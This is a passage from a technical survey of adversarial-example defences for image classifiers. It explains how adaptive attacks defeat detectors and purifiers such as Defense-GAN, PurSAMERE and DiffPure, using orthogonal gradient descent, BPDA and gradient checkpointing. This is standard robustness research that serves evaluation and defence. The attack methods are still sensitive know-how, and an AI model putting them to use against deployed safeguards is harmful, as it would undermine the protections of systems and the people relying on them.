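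| Dropout variance | Sum over fixed copies | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times as large |

On MNIST, the two largest changes to images were close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, all the changes were imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, because the attacker had to find an image that fooled many different networks. Second networks did worst, failing even when the attacker did not know the parameters. Against the extra-class defence, an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

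One detector depended on an accident of the data. It used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ranked by importance, to detect adversarial MNIST digits by their unusually heavy reliance on the least important patterns. Those patterns were concentrated on the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and slightly above zero after an attack. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared.

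### Wasted perturbation

A more common approach is to add the two losses together. The attacker looks for an image within the budget that minimises

L(x′) + λ · D(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the attacker's target class and λ is a weight. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe how this can fail. The search may push the detector's score far below zero, where the image passes with plenty to spare, while the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this perturbation waste, because the attacker has used up part of the budget on a condition that the image already met. With a smaller λ, the opposite can happen.

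Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradients at one point in the search are ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇D = (−2, 1). A small step of size α against the gradient of the weighted sum L + λD lowers L by α(10 − 5λ) and D by α(5λ − 5). Both fall only if λ is between 1 and 2. With λ = 3, D falls by 10α but L rises by 5α, so the image becomes less suspicious to the detector but moves further from being misclassified. With λ = 0.2, L falls by 9α but D rises by 4α. The attacker doesn't know the right range in advance, and it can change during the search, so a single weight may not work throughout.

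### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with two rules that work on one condition at a time. Under both rules, the attacker computes a direction v, moves from x to x − αv, and projects the result back into the budget.

Selective gradient descent uses

v = ∇L, if the classifier does not yet return the target class

v = ∇D, if it does

If a step against the detector makes the classifier return some other class, the next step targets the classifier again. The weakness of alternating is that each kind of step can undo the other. In the two-pixel example, a step along ∇L lowers L by 10α but raises D by 5α. A step along ∇D then lowers D by 5α but raises L by 5α. If the gradients stay the same, the two steps together lower L by 5α and leave D unchanged.

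Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other condition:

v = ∇L − (∇L · ∇D / ‖∇D‖²) ∇D, if the classifier does not yet return the target class

v = ∇D − (∇D · ∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L, if it does

In the example, ∇L · ∇D = −5 and ‖∇D‖² = 5, so the first rule gives (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). This is perpendicular to ∇D, since (1, 2) · (−2, 1) = 0. The step lowers L by 5α and, to a first approximation, leaves D unchanged. The second rule gives (−0.5, 1.5), which lowers D by 2.5α and leaves L unchanged. Together, the two steps lower L by as much as the selective pair does, and they also lower D.

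The formula printed in the paper differs from the rules above. Its first case subtracts proj_{∇L} ∇D, which in standard notation means the projection of ∇D onto ∇L. That projection is a multiple of ∇L, so subtracting it changes the step's length but leaves the step parallel to ∇L. In the example, the printed formula gives (4.5, 1.5), and the step raises D by 7.5α. The paper's text describes the result as orthogonal to ∇D, which requires subtracting the projection of ∇L onto ∇D, as in the rules above. Bryniarski and colleagues may have written the two vectors in the reverse of the usual order.

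The attacker must also use the gradient itself to keep the step orthogonal. Keeping only its signs, as PGD often does for an l-infinity budget, would change (1, 2) to (1, 1), and the step would raise D again.

The orthogonal rule is in effect a weighted sum of the two gradients, with the weight recalculated at every step. When the gradients point in broadly similar directions, the weight is negative, so the rule removes movement that would have helped with both conditions, while selective descent keeps it. This difference may be why neither rule was always better in practice.

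### Four detectors attacked in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tried the rules on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken.

- The honeypot defence plants a weakness in the classifier during training. Small squares of pixels act as a trapdoor to each class, and an attack that follows the gradient is likely to end up exploiting one. The detector compares the image's neuron activations with those that the trapdoor causes, and rejects it if they are too similar.
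- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers, for both normal and attacked images.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector runs the image through the classifier and through a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform. A large difference between the outputs counts as a sign of attack, on the theory that adversarial examples lie near sharply curved decision boundaries.
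- The steganalysis detector borrows a method for finding messages hidden in pictures. It collects statistics on the differences between neighbouring pixels, which an attack tends to disturb.

The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen target class and passed the detector when the detector's false-positive rate was 5%.

| Detector | Data | Reported by its authors, budget 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
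|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | – | 100% |

The larger budget is the usual 8/255. The researchers who proposed the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis defences confirmed that the attacked images passed. Even when the honeypot was set to reject half of all normal images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time at the smaller budget according to the results table, although the text gives a figure above 99.9%.

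The steganalysis result needs more caution because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that defence with a small neural network in place of its ensemble of classifiers, and did not test its richer set of pixel statistics. More generally, they compared their attacks with the figures in the original papers, not with a well-tuned weighted sum on the same detectors. The results therefore show that the detectors were weak, but not how much of the improvement came from avoiding waste. Bryniarski and colleagues also warned against applying the method blindly, since another detector may need a different attack.

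### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt detectors than the failures of individual ones. A system with a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within ε. Tramèr proved that any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2.

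The new classifier runs the original system on a possibly attacked image x̂. If the system returns a label, the classifier returns it. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts and returns the system's label for that image, or guesses if there is none.

Suppose the system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x, and the attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂.

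- If the system labels x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the system rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it.
- Whatever the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The system accepted it, so its label is correct.

The argument is familiar from error-correcting codes, which protect messages by allowing only certain strings of symbols, called codewords. If the codewords are far enough apart for the receiver to detect a given number of errors, the receiver can correct about half as many by choosing the nearest codeword. An accepted image corresponds to a codeword.

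Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. If an attacked image up to ε from the original passes this test, the point halfway between the two must have the same label as the attacked image. The halfway point is within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is robust, so both labels are correct. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

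Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims in 14 detector papers. He calculated the robust accuracy that each claim implied for a classifier at half the budget, and compared it with that of the best adversarially trained classifiers. Twelve papers implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known had 30%. Another had tested an adaptive attack, but on MNIST it claimed to detect changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as covering all attacks.

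The check can show that a detector's claim would be surprising, but not that the detector works. Even the surprise depends on assuming that robust classifiers are not limited mainly by computation. The construction has to search for an accepted image, which is generally intractable when the detector is a neural network, so a fast detector could exist at some budget even if no fast classifier were robust at half that budget. Tramèr thinks this unlikely to explain the published claims, because robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones, and the construction needs no additional training data. But Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time would help. Robust classifiers are also computationally hard to learn for some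 artificial tasks, and the theorem does not extend that difficulty to detectors.

Certified defences, which prove that no attack within a given size can succeed, provide some independent support for the theorem. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of size 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against attacks of size 8/255, which is close to what the theorem predicts.

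Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, add limits on computation to the theory. In their model, an attacker sends a batch of inputs and a defender may flag them. They prove that every classification task learnable within the given resource limits has at least one of the following: a single attack that beats every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attack's resources, or a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defence's resources. They do not establish which of these exists for photographs.

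The theorem also allows rejection to be useful, since doubling the budget a system can withstand is a real gain. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used Tramèr's construction to design a defence that rejects inputs near a decision boundary and also adapts its model to the unlabelled test images. They reported 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result without rejection. That comparison counts every rejection of an attacked image as a success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalises rejecting a perturbed image, by an amount that can depend on how far the image is from the original. This matters where refusing to answer does harm, since an attacker may be satisfied with making the system reject everything.

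### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

Researchers have mainly responded to these results by training detectors on attacks that target them. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and fine-tuned a separate detector on normal images mixed with new orthogonal-descent attacks on both networks. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255. Before this training, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but at a 5% false-positive rate the selective and orthogonal attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. After it, their average success rate was 2% or less.

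These figures probably overstate the detector's robustness. Lapid and colleagues found that the attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew, with success reaching 17% at some smaller budgets. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change. The attack at 16/255 must have missed images that it could have found. Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss now levelled off early at a high value, which they take as evidence of resilience, but an attack that had got stuck would produce the same curve.

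Tramèr's check gives another reason for doubt. One of the classifiers had a clean error rate of 6.6% on CIFAR-10. If false positives add 5% and no attack succeeds, robust accuracy is at least 88% at 16/255. This implies an inefficient classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than 20 percentage points above the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues cite as the best result at that budget.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report a more modest and more believable result. Their detector, which they call a verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it adversarially to recover the true class of images that fool the classifier and also push the verifier toward a wrong answer. At test time, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer.

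The verifier accepted 57% of the images that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier, at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of about 5%. Four simpler detectors, each attacked through its own score, accepted between 97% and 100% across the three datasets tested. Three different l-infinity attacks gave almost the same result for the verifier, which is some evidence that the optimisation had not stalled. When the verifier was not trained on adaptive attacks, it accepted 99.8% of the images. The method's other main idea, making the training attacks imitate the target class's typical neuron activations, improved accuracy on clean images but slightly weakened detection.

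The verifier did much worse on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean changes of up to 3.0, where about 96% of attacks passed. On STL-10, which has larger images, only 38% did. Image size may explain much of this difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of only 1.7, and a limit of 3.0 is well beyond anything the verifier trained on. At STL-10's usual resolution, the same change has a length of 5.2, so 3.0 is comparatively small.

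By Tramèr's arithmetic, the CIFAR-10 figures guarantee only about 30% robust accuracy at 8/255. This does not contradict the theorem, but it is less than half of what the best adversarially trained classifiers achieve at that budget without a detector. The verifier's advantage is that the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy on clean images, apart from those the system wrongly rejects.

### Detector tests in 2025 and 2026

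Direct attacks on the detector have become more common, but they differ in strength. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, uses a weighted sum but tries a range of weights. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, subtracts its detection statistic from the classifier's loss with a fixed weight of one, which could waste much of the attack's budget if the two quantities are on different scales. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also include attacks that take the detector into account.

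Some detectors are still tested on fixed attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains small classifiers on image features and evaluates them on examples from three standard attacks and a ready-made set of black-box examples. In particle physics, *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports that a detector cut the attack success rate from around 70% to 5–8%. The attacks came from other training runs, so they had not been optimised to get past the detector under test.

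## Defences that search for a clean image at test time

MagNet, APE-GAN and the guided denoiser clean an image in a single pass. Other purifiers search for a clean image by solving an optimisation problem for each input. The search makes them slow, and it makes gradient attacks difficult enough that several research teams have mistaken a failed attack for a robust defence.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generative adversarial network on clean images. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. To classify an image x, the defence looks for the code whose picture is closest to x:

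z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The defence then passes G(z*) to the classifier in place of x. It assumes that the generator can draw a digit but not the attacker's noise, so the picture closest to x should leave the noise out.

The distance has many local minima, so the defence starts from ten random codes, takes 200 gradient steps from each, and keeps the closest result. This took about 0.7 seconds per image. With searches of 100 steps, using ten starts instead of one raised accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 70% to 98%. Under a black-box attack, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, because a long search also starts to reproduce the attacker's noise.

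### Differentiating through the search

An attacker who wants the end-to-end gradient has to know how z* changes when x changes. Each step of the search is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖₂²

where η is the step size. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign, which would move the picture away from x.) Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

∂zₖ₊₁/∂x = (I − ηHₖ) · ∂zₖ/∂x + 2η J_G(zₖ)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, J_G is the generator's Jacobian, and Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to the code. The last term is the direct influence of x on this step. The first term is the influence of x through earlier steps, multiplied by I − ηHₖ. Where the squared distance curves downwards, or where the step is too long for the curvature, this matrix stretches vectors in some directions, and over 200 steps the gradient can explode. The attacker must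 also store or recompute every step, and the defence may switch abruptly from one restart's result to another's.

Unrolling the search can work when the surface is simple. The averaging purifier from the two-pixel example is a small Defense-GAN with the generator G(z) = (z, z), because the closest image with two equal pixels has both at the mean. Its H is always 4. With η = 0.1, the derivative of z with respect to the first pixel is 0.2 after one step, 0.32 after two and 0.392 after three, approaching the correct value of ½.

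Samangouei and colleagues attacked their defence by unrolling it. On MNIST, a Carlini and Wagner attack with no fixed limit on the change left between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy, depending on the classifier. Such an attack should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues suspected that unrolling had ruined the gradients. Another warning sign in the original tables is that the white-box fast gradient sign method was weaker than the black-box version, which was computed on a substitute network. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, the white-box attack left at least 95.6% accuracy on each of four classifiers, while the black-box attack left at most 93.6%.

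### Searching among the generator's own images

An attacker can avoid the search by looking for an adversarial example that the generator itself can produce. Athalye and colleagues started from the code closest to x and minimised

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. This is reparameterisation, since a perfect search would return any generated image unchanged. In the two-pixel example, the score of a generated image is 2z − 0.85. Lowering z from 0.5 to 0.4 immediately gives the successful change (−0.1, −0.1), which the identity version of BPDA misses.

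On MNIST, this method found a misclassified image for every digit tested. The average Euclidean change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the classifier alone. But the images usually failed against the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search returned a slightly different picture that the classifier classified correctly.

Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity as the substitute, which cut accuracy to 55%. The budget was a Euclidean length of about 4.0 (0.0051 in their units, which divide the length by the 784 pixels), nearly three times the average change that fooled the undefended classifier. As in the two-pixel example, the identity is a poor substitute because the search cancels any part of the change that the generator cannot reproduce.

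Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, whose 2019 revision contains the result, repaired the search over latent codes. They looked for the code that maximises

E_τ[ m( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

The margin m is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. The vector τ is a random shift of fixed length σ. The attacker averages over 100 such shifts at every step to find an image whose neighbours are also misclassified. When Defense-GAN's search then returns one of these neighbours, the classifier is likely to get it wrong too.

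| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Gradient passes through | Euclidean budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled search, Samangouei and colleagues | Classifier, generator and all search steps | None | 91.6–98.9% |
| Identity BPDA, Athalye and colleagues | Classifier only | 4.0 | 55% |
| Latent search with noise, Jalal and colleagues | Classifier and generator, once | 4.0 | 3% |

The 3% figure is for Athalye and colleagues' search settings of 20,000 steps and 20 restarts. With the original 200 steps and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 5% after Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image. Because the defence is randomised, repeated tries give the attack more chances to succeed by luck, so the 5% may slightly overstate its strength. Even so, nearly all of the accuracy that survived in 2018 did so because the attack was weak.

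Jalal and colleagues also used a latent search to train an MNIST classifier. The search found pairs of similar generated images that the classifier labelled differently. Under 40-step PGD with a Euclidean budget of 1.5, the classifier kept 96.3% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the best competing defence they tested. When the budget rose to 2.5, its accuracy fell by one point, while the two competing defences lost 14 and 22 points. Such a small drop resembles one of the five warning signs, so the classifier should be tested with a stronger attack than PGD.

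### Nine defences tested again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) covers nine defences that optimise either the image or the network's internal values for each input. The table compares each defence with its underlying classifier on CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). It also gives each defence's running time relative to that of the classifier alone.

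| Defence | What it does at test time | Reported accuracy | Accuracy when re-tested | Classifier alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Runs the image's features through a differential equation with stable end points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the values in each layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
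| Anti-adversary | Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes the outputs for two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards images that a discriminator rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a detector's score | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | Lowers the loss of a network trained to match altered copies of an image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
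| ADP | Follows a denoising network for a few steps | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

Five of the defences used a classifier that was already robust, and none improved on it. Four scored lower than the classifier alone, but some of these differences are too small to show harm. Several tests used only 1,000 images, and HD's effect on three classifiers ranged from −2.0 to +0.2 points. Croce and colleagues had to cut the batch size for contrastive reversal from 512 to 50, which may have weakened the defence.

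The other four defences did improve a weak classifier's accuracy. ADP added 34 points but multiplied the running time by 176, and the robust classifiers in the table score 49% to 67% without any search. AID-purifier also appeared to help on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where it raised a weak classifier from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack cut this to 25.0%, and ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40%.

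SODEF's original figure was too high because its evaluation included examples that AutoAttack had made for the underlying classifier. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it often fails against a robust classifier, so most of the supposedly attacked images were unchanged. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with these images. When they instead kept the changed image with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the classifier, accuracy was 52.2%.

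The anti-adversary can't add robustness even in principle, because making a classifier more confident in its answer does not change the answer. The defence only flattens the loss that gradient attacks rely on. An attack that used only the predicted labels left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defence.

Attacking self-supervised purification required a better version of BPDA. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over the search's intermediate images, instead of only the final one. This pushed the whole search path towards a wrong answer and reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

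Attacks on ADP, an energy-based purifier, need no substitute gradient because its steps are ordinary passes through a network, which standard software can differentiate. The strongest attack in the original paper treated the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and left 69.7% accuracy. An attack that used gradients through the purifier itself, averaged over 200 random draws, left 33.7%.

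### Test-time defences for CLIP

Similar defences have since appeared for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) changes each image, within a small limit, to move CLIP's internal representation of it as far as possible from the original. This resembles HD, but HD's tests used adversarially trained classifiers and this method uses ordinary CLIP, so HD's failure does not show whether this method also fails.

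Many tests of these defences are oblivious, meaning that the attack does not take the defence into account. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls attacking undefended CLIP the standard white-box setting, and argues that real attackers may have the public model without knowing what protects it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses AutoAttack and up to 100 steps of PGD, but computes every attack on undefended CLIP, a setting it calls "defense-oblivious".

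### PurSAMERE and the missing gradient

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, did give the attacker the whole defence, including its random numbers. Their purifier uses a score network, which estimates the direction s(y) in which a noisy image y becomes more probable. Moving y by σ² along this direction gives an estimate D(y) of the image before someone added noise of size σ. The purifier looks near its input for an image x with a low expected reconstruction error:

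R(x) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σΞ)‖₂²

where Ξ is random Gaussian noise. In other words, it prefers images that the network can recover after noise has blurred them. For small σ,

R(x) ≈ d + σ²‖s(x)‖₂² + 2σ² · tr(∇s(x))

The number of pixel values, d, is constant. The second term is smallest where the score is zero, which happens at peaks, troughs and saddle points of the probability. The last term measures total curvature and is negative at a peak, so it favours peaks over the others. To avoid narrow dips caused by errors in the network, each update uses the gradient at a nearby point where R is higher.

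The search makes 232 updates as σ falls from 50 to 0.01, and stays within a set radius of the input. It estimates R from four noise samples per update. Hoang and colleagues fixed the seeds for these samples, so the same input always gives the same output and the attacker does not need EOT. They also trained the classifier on purified images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The grey-box attacker has access to the classifier but not the purifier.

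| Search radius (Euclidean) | Clean images | Grey-box PGD, 20 steps | White-box identity BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

With 200 steps, BPDA left the defence with 67.9% accuracy on 1,000 images at the largest radius. This is close to the 20-step result, which suggests that more steps with the identity substitute would have gained little. It does not show that the substitute gives the right gradient direction, since in the two-pixel example extra steps along the identity's gradient would never have helped.

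The effect of the radius gives a specific reason for doubt. A larger radius made the purifier slightly worse against the grey-box attack but 21 points better against BPDA. A wider search may undo more of an adaptive attack, but it also lets the output move further from the input, which makes the identity a worse approximation. These tests cannot separate the two explanations. ADP is a troubling precedent. It used a score network from the same 2020 paper and scored almost the same as PurSAMERE under identity BPDA, but the exact gradient then halved its accuracy. PurSAMERE may not fall as far, because ADP is randomised and follows the network differently.

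Hoang and colleagues used the identity because projections and repeated optimisation make the purifier hard to differentiate. The projections have usable derivatives almost everywhere, so the main obstacles are the amount of computation and numerical stability. Each purification computes two gradients per update on four noise samples. The attacker would have to differentiate through all 1,856 resulting passes forwards and backwards through the score network. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn in *TARO* that attacks which leave out the inner loop or its higher-order gradients can make optimisation-based purifiers seem far more robust than they are.

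With an exact gradient, the attacker could see which changes survive the search. The fixed seeds would make the gradient easier to check, because the attacker could compare it with measured slopes without random variation. If the gradient exploded over the 232 updates, a failed attack would again prove little. The attacker could then look instead for misclassified images that the purifier leaves almost unchanged, as Jalal and colleagues did with Defense-GAN.

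## Diffusion purifiers: obtaining the correct gradient

Defense-GAN, ADP and PurSAMERE all adjust an image until it meets some criterion. A diffusion purifier also runs a network many times on each image, but it follows a fixed schedule, adding noise and then removing it in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and gains of up to 5.44 points over adversarial training. In later tests, its accuracy under attack was about 46%. Most of the difference comes from how the attacker computes the gradient.

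### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model is a network trained to generate pictures by removing noise. DiffPure takes one that already exists and leaves the classifier unchanged. It first adds noise to the possibly attacked image x, in a single calculation:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise time t runs from 0 to 1. The function β sets how fast the noise comes in. DiffPure then removes the noise in steps of length h:

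x(t − h) = x(t) + ½β(t)h · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

As in PurSAMERE, the score network s points towards more probable images, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. As h shrinks, these steps approach the continuous random motion described by a stochastic differential equation. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stopped adding noise at t\* = 0.1 and used h = 0.001, so the score network runs 100 times before the classifier receives x(0).

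They proved that adding noise never moves the distribution of attacked images further from that of clean images, and usually brings the two closer. But too much noise would erase the object in the picture, so t\* must be a compromise. At t\* = 0.1, α is about 0.9, so pixel values shrink by about 5% and gain noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use for pixels, that noise is about 41 of the 255 brightness steps, or five times the attacker's limit of 8.

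This comparison overstates how well the noise hides the attack, because the attacker can coordinate the change across all 3,072 pixel values. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the length of the whole change is about ten times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. The noise therefore does not hide the attack, and the score network has to remove much of it.

### Why the computation exhausts memory

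Number the images backwards from the output, so that x₀ is the purified image and x₁₀₀ is the noisy one. Let A_k be the Jacobian of the step from x_k to x_{k−1}. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂x_k = A_kᵀ · ∂L/∂x_{k−1}, for k = 1 to 100

∇ₓL = √α(t\*) · ∂L/∂x₁₀₀

where

A_k = I + ½βh · (I + 2 ∂s/∂x_k)

To multiply by A_kᵀ, standard software needs the values that every layer of the score network produced at step k. It normally stores these values for all steps during the forward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. The score network is smooth, so the derivative exists, but the attacker runs out of memory to compute it this way. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 GB of graphics memory, a fifth of the steps DiffPure needs.

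### The adjoint method and shortened surrogates

Nie and colleagues recognised the problem and used the adjoint method to test their own defence. This method stores only the purified image, then solves the differential equation backwards, reconstructing the earlier images and updating the gradient as it goes. Its memory use therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The adjoint gradient is exact in continuous time, but a computer takes finite steps, and a step back does not quite undo a step forward. Suppose a step takes x to x + 0.1x². Starting from 1, it gives 1.1, and its true derivative is 1.2. The step back from 1.1 gives 0.979, and the adjoint method evaluates the slope at 1.1 instead of 1, which gives a derivative of 1.22. DiffPure repeats this 100 times through a large network, so small errors can grow.

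Lee and Kim measured how much the adjoint method weakens an attack on a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, for which ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The same attack left 70.47% accuracy with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the exact gradient, so using the adjoint method missed about half of the successful attacks.

For the full DiffPure, they differentiated a shorter surrogate purifier, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the calculation is small enough to store. The attacker uses the surrogate only to find the adversarial image, which the defence then purifies in its usual 100 steps. With a 20-step surrogate, accuracy under attack was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method. Shorter surrogates imitate the defence less well, and accuracy was higher with them, at 50.12% for ten steps and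 62.93% for four.

### Why the identity suits JPEG but not diffusion

Many papers on diffusion purifiers used BPDA with the identity function as the purifier's substitute. JPEG compression shows when this is a good choice. Its rounding step is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, but if the stairs are ten units wide, raising the input by ten also raises the output by ten. The average slope is therefore 1, the same as the identity's. The identity is less accurate for fine detail that JPEG removes altogether, but it gives the right trend for changes large enough to survive the rounding.

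A diffusion purifier has a usable slope at every point, and that slope depends strongly on the direction of the change. Suppose that, in the two-pixel example, clean images vary a lot in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 1, and very little in the difference between the pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow bell curves and the score network is perfect, the purifier multiplies a change along a direction with standard deviation σ by

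ασ² / (ασ² + 1 − α)

With α = 0.9, the purifier keeps 90% of a change in brightness but only 8% of a change in the difference between the two pixels. The classifier's gradient was (3, −1), which is (1, 1) plus twice (1, −1). After passing back through the purifier, it becomes roughly (1.07, 0.73), so the attacker should darken both pixels. If the attacker instead uses the identity for the purifier's backward pass, the gradient stays at (3, −1). The attacker then darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, a change the purifier almost entirely removes.

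Real images have thousands of such directions, and tests on them show the same failure. Three teams attacked DiffPure with identity BPDA, and its accuracy under attack was between 80% and 82% each time. One of the teams, Du, Hill and Cai, also ran PGD with the exact gradient on the same 510 images, which cut accuracy from 80.39% to 43.53% (*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, 2026). The same mistake occurs with defences that don't use diffusion. Lee and Kim found that DISCO, a denoiser that predicts each pixel's clean colour, had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA and 0% when they differentiated through it directly.

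### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing produces the exact gradient with little memory by doing part of the calculation twice. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and stores only the image after each step, along with the random numbers used. The backward pass then repeats the following for each step, starting from the purified image:

1. Load the stored image x_k and run that one step again, this time keeping the score network's internal values.
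2. Multiply the gradient received so far by A_kᵀ.
3. Discard the internal values and move on to x_{k+1}.

Only one step's internal values are in memory at any time. A hundred stored CIFAR-10 images take up little more than a megabyte, so lengthening the purifier increases running time but adds little memory use. The same method would remove memory as an obstacle to differentiating PurSAMERE.

Du and colleagues report that recomputing the steps takes roughly twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. On their hardware, an attack took 18 minutes per image with checkpointing and about 4 with a surrogate. The adjoint method took 23 minutes and was also less accurate than checkpointing.

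Even so, a thorough test takes a lot of compute. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a modified diffusion purifier, first re-tested DiffPure with 200 PGD steps, averaging over 20 random purifications at each. This takes 400,000 denoising steps per image, and the attacker has to compute each one twice forwards and once backwards.

### From 70.64% to about 46%

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, tried to improve the loss as well as the gradient. They worried that a signal from the classifier would vanish or explode on its way back through thousands of layers, so they added a second loss that acts on the intermediate images:

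L = L_class + λ · E_t[ w(t) · d(x_t, x′_t) ]

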